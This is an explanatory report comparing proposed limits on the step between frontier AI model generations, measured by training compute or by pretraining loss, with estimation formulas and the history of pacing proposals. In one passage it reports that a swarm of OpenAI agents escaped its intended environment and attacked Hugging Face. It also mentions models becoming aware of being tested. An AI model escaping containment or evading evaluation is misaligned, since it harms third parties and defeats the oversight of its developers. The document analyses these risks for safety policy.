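# Limiting the Step Between AI Model Generations: Compute Limits and Capability Limits Compared

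## What a limit on the step between AI models would restrict

A limit on the step between AI models is a proposed rule under which each new model may exceed an earlier one by no more than a fixed amount. It concerns frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, which a handful of companies build. Supporters hope that small enough steps will give people a fair chance to understand each model before the next one arrives. A regulator would have to choose whether to measure what goes into a model, chiefly computing power, or how the model performs, for example on tests. These can change at quite different rates, so a limit on one may barely restrict the other.

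### How developers make a frontier model

A language model is a network of many billions of adjustable numbers. In *pretraining*, the first and most general stage of training, the network repeatedly predicts the next word or part of a word in an enormous body of text, and a training program adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce its errors. The result is a *base model*. Its *pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts text it was not trained on, so lower is better. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

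A base model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant, so developers use *post-training* to turn it into something people can use. They fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, and they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Lockwood, in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, quotes Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that pretraining leaves a model with a vast range of humanlike "personas", and that post-training mostly selects among these, though it can also teach the model how to go about its tasks. A model's abilities can therefore still change after pretraining ends.

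Developers then test the model. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so a model that solves 300 of 500 problems might score 60%. A *capability index* combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Developers also test for dangerous abilities and for alignment, which is whether the model pursues what its developers intend. Companies usually use a new model internally before they release it to the public, and one of those uses is building the next model. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that its model Astra had to pass before wider use inside the company.

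A *generation* is any model that counts as the successor of an earlier one under the limit. The earlier model is the *baseline*, and the difference or ratio between the two is the *increment*.

### Why small steps might help

Developers learn a model's faults largely by using it. They find out which instructions it misreads, when it cheats on a task, and which kinds of monitoring catch the cheating. If the next model is only slightly stronger, most of this knowledge should still apply, and the surprises should be small enough to fix. The old tests may be too easy for a far stronger model, and it may fool the old monitors. Lehane gives OpenAI's aim as "using each generation of AI to help make the next one safer", and a small step would presumably also make a model better at checking its successor.

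The argument depends on several assumptions. One is that danger rises fairly smoothly with capability. *The Checklist*, an outline of what an AI developer would need to do to succeed at safety, explicitly assumes that risk and capability "track each other in a relatively predictable way", but concedes that this is not guaranteed. Another is that the quantity the rule limits tracks the capabilities that matter. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of draft regulations from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treats even the pace of AI progress as an imperfect proxy for what the group wants to reduce, the risk of an irreversible catastrophe.

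A small step between models teaches something only if someone studies the new model, and ten small steps without such study amount to one large one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says he thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people very effectively, so studying them would have taught little about the dangers of later ones. He now considers current models a rich source of evidence, and believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* says that in some realistic scenarios, AI kills or disempowers the whole human species unless significant restraint gives alignment research more time.

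The most obvious objection is that a small measured increase in capability can still make a model dangerous. A model that can carry out every stage of a cyberattack except the last does little harm, but a slightly better successor could complete the attack. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) broke out of the environment they were meant to stay in and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was minimal, but Amodei argues that a swarm with the same degree of misalignment and greater capability could have caused a catastrophe, and he worries that such a swarm might be 6–12 months away. On this account, the agents are already misaligned enough to cause a catastrophe and lack only the capability. Their successors might gain the last of that capability in a step well within any plausible limit.

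A defender of step limits can answer that the first model over the line would be only just over it, so people would probably notice and recover. That is a fair answer only for harms people can recover from. The AI Futures Project writes that evaluation after the fact does not work "when a single failure is irreversible and unacceptable". A company can also aim for a small step and get a larger one, and the project's members want companies to have a plan ready for a training run that turns out more capable than expected. A step limit seems best understood as a way to make surprises smaller. It does not establish that a particular next model is safe to build or use.

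### The general form of the rule

Every version of the rule has the same skeleton. Choose a quantity Q that has a value for any model, choose a baseline model and a limit, and then require either

Q(new) − Q(old) ≤ d

or

Q(new) ÷ Q(old) ≤ r

where Q(old) is the baseline's value and d or r is the limit. (For pretraining loss, where lower is better, the subtraction runs the other way.)

A limit on training compute is more naturally a ratio than a difference, because a fixed difference would become proportionally stricter with every generation. Adding 10^26 FLOP to a training run of 10^26 doubles it, while adding the same amount to a run of 10^27 raises it by a tenth. A difference fits better for a capability index whose designers meant equal distances to represent roughly equal progress. The two forms are interchangeable in principle, because capping the ratio in Q at r is the same as capping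 the difference in log Q at log r.

Four choices remain before the formula restricts anything.

A limit could apply to training compute, test results or pretraining loss. A company can calculate training compute before a run starts, and an outsider can in principle check the figure against chips and electricity use. But compute is not harmful in itself, and better methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount. Test results are a more direct measure of what people fear, but they are available only once there is a model to test. Pretraining loss falls between the two. It reflects better methods as well as more compute, but it is measured before post-training, so it misses what post-training adds.

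**Whose model is the baseline.** Suppose the limit is 5 points on some index, and company A's best model scores 100 and company B's scores 90. If each company counts from its own last model, B may build up to 95. If everyone counts from the best model anywhere, B may build up to 105, a jump of 15 from its own last model. Which version is better depends on whether B can use what A learned from its model. If A has published its tests and monitoring methods, B can perhaps use them, and the jump is less alarming than it looks. If that knowledge is mostly in the heads and code of A's staff, B would be handling a model far outside its experience. But if each company counts from its own last model, B can never catch up while A uses its full allowance, and a newcomer has no baseline.

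The rule must also specify whether an unreleased model can serve as the baseline. If it can, a company might build several successive models in private, each within the limit, and then release one far beyond anything the public has seen.

**When to measure.** A regulator could apply the limit to the plan for a training run, to the finished base model, to the model after post-training, or at release. If it measures early, it has to rely on compute or forecasts. Measuring later shows more of what the model can do, but by then the company has paid for the model and thieves can steal it. Waiting until release would miss internal use. That is a large gap if the main worry is AI that speeds up AI research, because that work happens inside the companies. The AI Futures Project's simplest option, a temporary pause, therefore covers internal models as well as public ones.

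A limit on the step between models has to define what counts as a new model. Companies update their models often, and many updates are minor. Counting every update as a generation would mean measuring each one, but exempting updates would let a company keep training one model under the same name indefinitely without facing the limit. If each update becomes the baseline for the next, the total gain can also exceed the limit. With a limit of 5 points, four successive updates of 4 points each would all pass, and the model would end 16 points above where it began.

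### Steps, rates and ceilings

Those four updates show a more general weakness. A limit per generation restricts the size of each step but not how often a company may take one. If each generation may use at most twice the training compute of the one before, a company that trains one generation a year can double its compute in that year. With a new generation every three months, it can reach 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 times its starting compute, and with one every month, 2^12 = 4,096 times. The rule would allow this, although the company would run out of money and chips long before then.

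A step limit restricts the rate of growth only if it comes with a minimum interval between generations. If each generation can exceed the last by at most a factor r, and at least t years must pass between them, long-run growth is at most a factor of r^(1/t) a year. Doubling every six months, for example, gives a factor of four a year. The interval also provides time to study each generation before the next, which is part of the justification for a step limit. Shrinking intervals are a near-term concern. Amodei's first reason for slowing down is that AI progress has been drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. He calls this recursive self-improvement, and its most obvious effect would be to bring generations closer together.

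By contrast, a limit per year, such as four times as much compute, caps the speed of growth but lets a company use the whole allowance in one jump. If unused allowance carries over, a company that waited three years could make a jump of 64 times. A limit per generation protects the usefulness of lessons from earlier models, while a limit per year protects the time to learn new ones. Protecting both would require both limits, or a limit per generation with a minimum interval between generations.

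A fixed ceiling has no baseline, so steps below it can be of any size. *Keep the Future Human* proposes ceilings of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP per second for running it. Under the training ceiling, a developer whose largest run so far took 10^25 FLOP could go straight to 10^27, a hundredfold increase, but no further. A ceiling that rises on a timetable comes close to a yearly limit. The AI Futures Project defines pacing in roughly this way, as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level come into existence in a given jurisdiction.

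### Where the idea comes from

*Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023), by OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, included an early proposal for a yearly limit on capability growth. It suggested two ways the leading developers might coordinate. Major governments could set up a joint project, or the developers could agree, with the backing of a new organisation, that capability growth at the frontier "is limited to a certain rate per year". The paper gave no rate and no unit of capability. For a related proposal, an international inspectorate for every project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, it did suggest a way to measure, saying that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way".

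The idea returned to prominence three years later, on 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories, and Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324 a few days later. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that this might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political means of controlling the pace of automated AI development, but did not propose a limit of any kind. In the text, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*,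 they acknowledged that the world lacks such tools today.

The signatories also said that companies do not slow down by themselves because each is under intense pressure from its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) similarly reported that the builders of AI increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary, but that no single company can risk going first. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

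Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed within days and set out a three-step plan. First, companies would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to at once and which Amodei regards as the key to verifying any promise about pace. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government support where competition among them makes such agreements legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Pacing here means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that third parties confirm it, not that training halts. The word "unchecked" suggests that progress might go faster once evaluators have examined it, but the outline of the plan does not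 specify what quantity to limit or where to set the limit. In November, Amodei turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which lists "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" and pacing the frontier as two separate principles.

Nobody has settled what to measure. Lehane, writing for OpenAI in September 2026, left it to governments to develop common ways of measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 initially uses thresholds of training compute, but to decide which companies safety rules should cover, not to limit the size of steps. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company plans to move to capability thresholds eventually, because the compute that a dangerous model needs will probably fall. A proposal of November 2026 would measure the step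 by pretraining loss. After the July statement appeared, the AI Futures Project developed options that would variously restrict how companies divide up their compute, how old or how capable a model may be if it helps with AI research, and how much risk a company may run in a month.

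## Training compute as the measure

A limit on training compute uses the ratio form of the rule. The increment is C(new) ÷ C(old), where C is the number of operations used to train each model. With a limit of 2 and a baseline of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the next model may use up to 8 × 10^25 FLOP. It is hard to decide which operations count toward C. It is also hard to know how much capability a given C produces, because that changes from year to year.

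### How to estimate it

One standard estimate starts from the model. Write N for the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D for the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the network reads in training. Then

C ≈ 6ND

To process one token, the network performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds another 4. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model of 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

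C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

In the formula, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, which in many recent models is only part of the total. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, so setting N to 671 billion would overstate its training compute by a factor of about 18.

The other estimate starts from the hardware:

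C ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is often around 40%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. The later H100 performs roughly 10^15 a second, so 16,000 of them at 40% utilisation would need about 69 days to match the training compute of Llama 3.1.

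The formula based on N and D relies on what the company reports about its model. Outsiders can check the hardware estimate more easily, using chip purchases or a cloud provider's records, but the company could still misreport utilisation. A company that achieves 45% and reports 30% understates its compute by a third.

Heim and Koessler note that nobody has standardised how training compute is measured, and they think the details are not critical, because the compute in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. That seems right for a fixed threshold, where a 30% error changes the date when frontier models reach it by about two months. A step limit is more sensitive, because a 30% error in the figure for only one of the two models can turn a ratio of 1.7 into 2.2. Errors that affect both models equally cancel out, so a step limit needs a consistent method more than a perfect one.

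### The case for compute

Supporters of using compute as a measure have mostly argued for thresholds, meaning amounts of training compute above which a developer owes the government reports or tests. Most of Heim and Koessler's reasons also apply to a step limit. Developers can easily calculate training compute and can estimate it before training starts, so a regulator could reject a plan before anyone has built the model. Cloud providers and other outsiders can verify it without learning trade secrets. A compute limit is hard to evade because a company that cuts its compute will generally get a weaker model. Compute also tracks cost, so rules based on it tend to leave small companies and universities alone. It loosely tracks risk as well. Researchers have measured scaling laws, in which loss falls steadily as compute rises, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable.

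*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law and AI, gives much the same list and adds that compute is objective, because nobody has to judge what a model can do. This would matter a good deal in a dispute between a regulator and a company with billions of dollars at stake, because the company could challenge a capability test by arguing about how the regulator had prompted the model or graded its answers. The article also suggests that agencies could treat a change in training compute as one sign of how much a regulated product has changed. It calls this idea speculative, but the idea comes close to measuring an increment. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, might use it in deciding whether new software for a medical device needs a fresh review.

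Still, both works give compute a smaller role than a step limit would. They propose it as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and Heim and Koessler say that compute alone should generally not determine which safeguards a developer must adopt. If the filter picks out a harmless model, the mistake wastes a few weeks of testing. A step limit has no later stage to correct its mistakes, which either block a harmless model or let a large jump through.

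### The 0.2 OOMs target

In March 2023, *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023) proposed that humanity limit growth in the compute used for training runs to 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year until 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so compute would grow by a factor of 10^0.2 ≈ 1.58 each year. At that rate, it doubles every 18 months and grows a hundredfold in a decade. Nardo put the actual growth rate at the time at 0.5 OOMs a year, or a factor of about 3.2.

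The target is a ceiling that rises on a timetable, starting from 10^24 FLOP in January 2022:

log10 C(max) = 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)

This gives a ceiling of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for 2026 and 4 × 10^29 for 2050. Nardo chose a starting date in the past so that nobody could win a looser limit by dragging out the negotiations. But frontier models already far exceeded the limit. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier, and by the estimate Nardo used, 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the target would not have allowed such a model until March 2029. It would not have allowed Llama 3.1 405B until late that year. In practice, the proposal would have paused the training of anything larger than GPT-4 for six years, then allowed slow growth.

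Nardo gave no argument for 0.2 in particular, and deliberately left the measure out of the target's wording, hoping that people with different reasons and different policies could agree on one number, as they had with the 2°C limit on global warming. Nardo did suggest a measure, which counts every operation since a model's training began from scratch. A model built on top of another inherits the other's count, and a combination of several models gets the sum of theirs. If a major new method lets developers reach the same test scores with a fraction 1/r of the compute, regulators multiply the count for any model that uses the method by r. This last rule addresses the most serious objection to compute limits, but it requires someone to determine r.

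### How fast methods improve

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain in training efficiency since a reference date. For example, a run of 10^26 FLOP using methods three times as efficient as those at the reference date has an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

Suppose that each year a company is allowed to double its training compute and training methods become three times as efficient. After one year, its new model has 2 × 3 = 6 times the effective compute of the old one, and after two years the factor is 36. Even if the company never increased its training compute, its effective compute would still triple each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the same rate in terms of chips: a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022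 would take about 1,000 in 2024.

A twofold limit would still slow progress, but by less the faster methods improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. If methods improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year without the limit and sixfold with it. In orders of magnitude, that is 1.18 a year against 0.78, a slowdown of about a third. If methods actually improve tenfold a year, the figures are 1.7 and 1.3, and the slowdown is less than a quarter.

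The rate is known only roughly. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study in which Ho and colleagues examined 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, meaning it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or yearly factors between about 1.8 and 6.3.

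Later estimates range much more widely. Anson Ho collected them in February 2026 in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's 2025 estimate is again threefold, but with a range from 2 to 40. Scher's, from the same year, is 20-fold, with a range from 2 to 200. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also compared individual models directly and found a median of about tenfold a year, with single cases from twofold to 400-fold, but it describes this method as quite unreliable. Ho's own best guess, counting post-training, is tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

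The lower figures have some recent support. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate of 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that this nearly matches both the 2024 study and Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold. The match would be more convincing if the estimates measured the same thing, but the 3.2 comes from the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed test score, and the cost of running a model can fall faster or more slowly than the cost of training one.

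The data are thin because companies rarely publish their training compute, so researchers compare a few models from different companies. In an extreme case that Ho gives, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. The difference probably arose because xAI used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI did. If it came entirely from a month of progress in methods, methods would be improving by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, a year. A regulator would reject that figure, but would have to estimate the rate of improvement from the same sort of data.

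A compute limit might also slow the improvement in methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured gains come from two changes: the move from an older kind of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both changes help more in larger runs. The 2024 study's rate would amount to a gain of about 22,000-fold over ten years, but for small runs of 10^16 FLOP the real gain could be as little as 20-fold. If this pattern holds at the frontier, a company that cannot scale up also loses part of the efficiency gain, and the sixfold figure is too high. The evidence is shaky, though. The experiments stop at 10^18 FLOP, and Ho objects that the conclusions about large runs extrapolate across five orders of magnitude. Ho also suspects that better training data explains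 much of the recent progress, and it is unclear how far gains from better data depend on scale.

Discovering new methods takes little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, would still have allowed about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100 chips. The experiments for the original transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the compute later used to train Llama 3.1 405B. These estimates cover only published experiments, so the true totals, including failures and large-scale checks, are higher. But it seems that researchers could keep finding better methods under almost any limit on the size of training runs,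 even if some of those methods would not bring their full benefit until the limit rose.

### Which operations count

Estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pretraining run and leave out test runs and post-training, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. In 2025, Somala, Ho and Krier, writing for Epoch AI, described three ways in which a count goes wrong even when it includes both pretraining and post-training.

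The same amount of training compute can produce very different gains in capability. OpenAI's o1 was an early "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. It scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. GPT-4o, the model from which OpenAI probably made it, scored 48% and 50%. The additional training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. That would have raised total training compute by a factor of at most about 1.1, which almost any step limit would have allowed. Part of the gain came from letting the model think for longer, which takes no training compute. DeepSeek raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71% with reinforcement learning that took a fifth as much compute as pretraining, which raised total training compute by a factor of 1.2.

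Training compute can fall from one model generation to the next even as capability rises, so this measure can count an advance as a step backwards. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

The usual count also leaves out the compute that other models use. Developers use existing models to write training text, known as synthetic data, and for Microsoft's phi-4 this took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. They train reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. They may also train a small model to imitate a large one without counting the large one's compute. Epoch AI also points out that tools and running time make a model more capable after training, and no count of training operations can include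 them.

Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute. They argue that scaling laws describe pretraining, and that fine-tuning happens too often and in too many places to keep measuring. They also argue that fine-tuning uses little compute, usually about 1% as much as pretraining and 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. They accept that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The argument that fine-tuning uses little compute was reasonable in 2024, but a year later Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- or fivefold a year for pretraining, and could soon make up most of the total.

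Whether a model passes can easily depend on which compute is counted. Suppose a baseline model used 10 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for everything else, and its successor used 19 for pretraining, 6 for reinforcement learning and 5 for synthetic data. If only pretraining is counted, the increment is 19 ÷ 10 = 1.9, and the successor passes a twofold limit. If all compute is counted, the increment is 30 ÷ 11 ≈ 2.7, and the successor fails.

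A broad count seems the better choice, but it creates a problem under a step limit. Companies would want a low count for the new model, as they would under a threshold, but a high count for the baseline, because a larger baseline raises the next allowance. A company could run today's training wastefully, or assign failed runs to today's model, to build a bigger one next year. One remedy would be to count compute broadly for the new model and narrowly for the baseline, with failed runs excluded from the baseline altogether. A nominal limit of 2 would then allow somewhat less than a doubling of compute.

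### Tightening the limit over time

The natural response to algorithmic progress is to lower the compute limit as methods improve. Heim and Koessler expect the relationship between compute and risk to shift gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. For a step limit, the adjustment is simple in principle. If methods improve by a factor of a each year, and the regulator will accept effective compute growing by a factor of g each year, then the compute limit should be r = g ÷ a. The table assumes g = 6 and covers the range of a that Ho considers likely.

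| Yearly improvement in methods | Total gain if compute may double | Limit on compute that keeps the total at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4× | 3× |
| 3× | 6× | 2× |
| 10× | 20× | 0.6× |
| 50× | 100× | 0.12× |

At one end of the range, companies could triple their compute every year, while at the other they would have to cut it by 88%. If a regulator assumed threefold progress but the true figure was tenfold, the gain would be 20-fold instead of sixfold, and the regulator might not find out for a year or more. A cautious regulator could assume tenfold progress from the start, but would then have to require every frontier company to make its next training run smaller than its last, based on an estimate that its own author has little confidence in.

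Epoch AI accepts that periodic updates could work if the only change were better pretraining methods, but doubts that they are enough while developers keep adding new kinds of training whose effects nobody has measured well. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that policymakers be able to replace a metric as well as change its value. For a step limit, that would mean dropping compute if it stopped tracking capability.

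Some rules set their threshold relative to the largest training run so far, so the threshold rises as runs grow. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would exceed different thresholds. They expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with the number of new ones increasing each year. Their median forecast for a threshold at a tenth of the largest run was a steady 14 to 16 models a year. A relative threshold would be a convenient way to decide which companies a step limit covers, but it tracks the growth of compute and ignores better methods. If better methods cut the compute needed for the same capability threefold each year, a run a tenth the size of today's largest could match it in about two years, and the threshold might by then have risen well above that run.

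Using the largest existing run as everyone's baseline would let two companies leapfrog each other. If they took turns doubling the largest run, each company's new model would use four times the compute of its previous one.

Any schedule set in advance also assumes that methods improve at a fairly steady rate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, found that the loss of OpenAI's base models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. In *gw's Shortform*, the commentator gw (2026) takes as the default explanation that OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with pretraining, applied two years of research at once, and then scaled up with compute it already had. On this account, a compute limit would have restrained the scaling up, but a schedule based on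 the average yearly improvement would have missed two years of better methods arriving in a single step. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who is unsure that loss is the right measure for pacing but considers it much better than "just compute", because efficiency gains appear to make up a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

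## Pretraining loss as the measure

Suppose a company finds a training method that is three times as efficient and spends the savings on a better model. Its training compute stays the same, but its pretraining loss falls. A limit on loss would therefore catch the kind of progress that a limit on compute lets through. It uses the difference form of the rule, with the subtraction reversed:

L(old) − L(new) ≤ d

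Here L is the loss of each base model, and d is the largest fall that the rule allows.

### What loss measures

A language model reads text as tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a confident wrong one costs a lot. *Cross-entropy loss* is the average over a test text of n tokens:

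L = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pn) ÷ n

Suppose the text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The three losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, L, is 0.77. *Perplexity* is e^L, here about 2.15, which means that the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among 2.15 equally likely tokens. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so researchers use "log-perplexity" and "cross-entropy loss" for the same number.

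Loss also measures how well a model can compress text. A program that uses the model to compress text needs fewer bits for tokens to which the model assigns higher probability. It averages L ÷ ln 2 bits per token, which is 1.1 bits in the example.

### Between compute and capability

Anything that improves prediction lowers the loss, including more compute, a better network design and cleaner data, so a regulator who limits loss does not have to estimate how fast methods are improving. Having to make that estimate is the main difficulty with tightening a compute limit over time. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Jared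 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. A limit on the growth of training compute would do little to slow such a developer.

Loss is also available early. Developers can use scaling laws to predict it from smaller runs, and can measure it as soon as pretraining ends. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

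But a loss of 0.76 does not show whether a model can write malware or design an experiment. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that loss measures how well a model predicts tokens, not whether it can solve tasks, although he is struck by how well it still correlates with models' apparent performance. *GPT 4.5* quotes a remark from the team behind that model that lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

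Loss is a difficult measure partly because it averages over mostly easy tokens. Suppose that ten tokens in every thousand decide whether a program works, and that a new model gives each of them a probability of 50%, up from 10% in the old model. If nothing else changes, average loss falls by 10 × ln 5 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.016. The new model might write far better programs, but this drop in loss would be hard to distinguish from one caused by slightly better prediction of punctuation.

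### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI published the loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and colleagues count 13 models, all measured on one fixed set of text from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. The loss is 0.904 for GPT-4o (released in 2024), 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 0.732 for an unreleased model of November 2026, according to 机器之心. The geometric average of the probability the models give to the correct next token (e^−L, where L is the loss) therefore rose from 40% to 47% and then 48%.

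Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities emerge mainly through progress on compression. Extrapolating from recent models, he predicts "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage at length. The range includes the point at which a model needs exactly one bit per token, or gives the correct token a typical probability of one half, though Pachocki's argument does not depend on this. He does not know what the capabilities will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today. He also expects the main current methods of auditing alignment to get worse, and models to become more aware that they are being tested or trained.

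He therefore proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring (in which a monitor reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers). Further limits would follow, each with its own milestone.

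This differs from the general form of a step limit in two ways. First, the milestone replaces a minimum interval, so the wait lasts as long as the safety work does. Second, every company would face the same line, so a company far behind could reach it in one generation. The gap between one line and the next would restrict the step only for companies already at the frontier.

机器之心 lists Pachocki's reasons for choosing loss. Loss sums up a wide range of abilities in one number, and it saturates less easily than a benchmark on which models approach full marks. Developers can also use it as a warning of untested abilities, and they can measure it before reinforcement learning, which may carry risks of its own. The last two reasons seem the strongest, because no benchmark of finished models offers either.

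### How much time a step of loss is worth

Cotra and colleagues fit two straight lines to OpenAI's series. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Suppose the limit is 0.02 per generation:

- at the old rate, 0.02 ÷ 0.022 ≈ 0.91 years, or about eleven months of progress
- at the new rate, 0.02 ÷ 0.156 ≈ 0.13 years, or about seven weeks

At the old rate, a company that trains a new generation every six months would have lowered its loss by 0.011 each time, well within the limit. At the new rate, it would lower its loss by 0.078 each time, about four times what the limit allows. A loss limit therefore becomes more restrictive when methods improve faster, without anyone revising it. Like any step limit, though, it restricts the yearly rate only if it comes with a minimum interval between generations.

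The new rate is uncertain. METR now estimates that it is four to ten times the old one, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If the old rate is right, a limit of 0.02 corresponds to about five to twelve weeks of progress. At a rate of 0.156 a year, OpenAI's unreleased model would be about two and a half months from the top of Pachocki's range and four months from the bottom. If gw is right that OpenAI was catching up on two years of delayed improvements, the rate may soon drop again.

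Measurement error could also explain part of the acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and that OpenAI admits the test text is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, and the series may not correct for this, but that change came too early to explain a break in 2026. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the series is an artefact.

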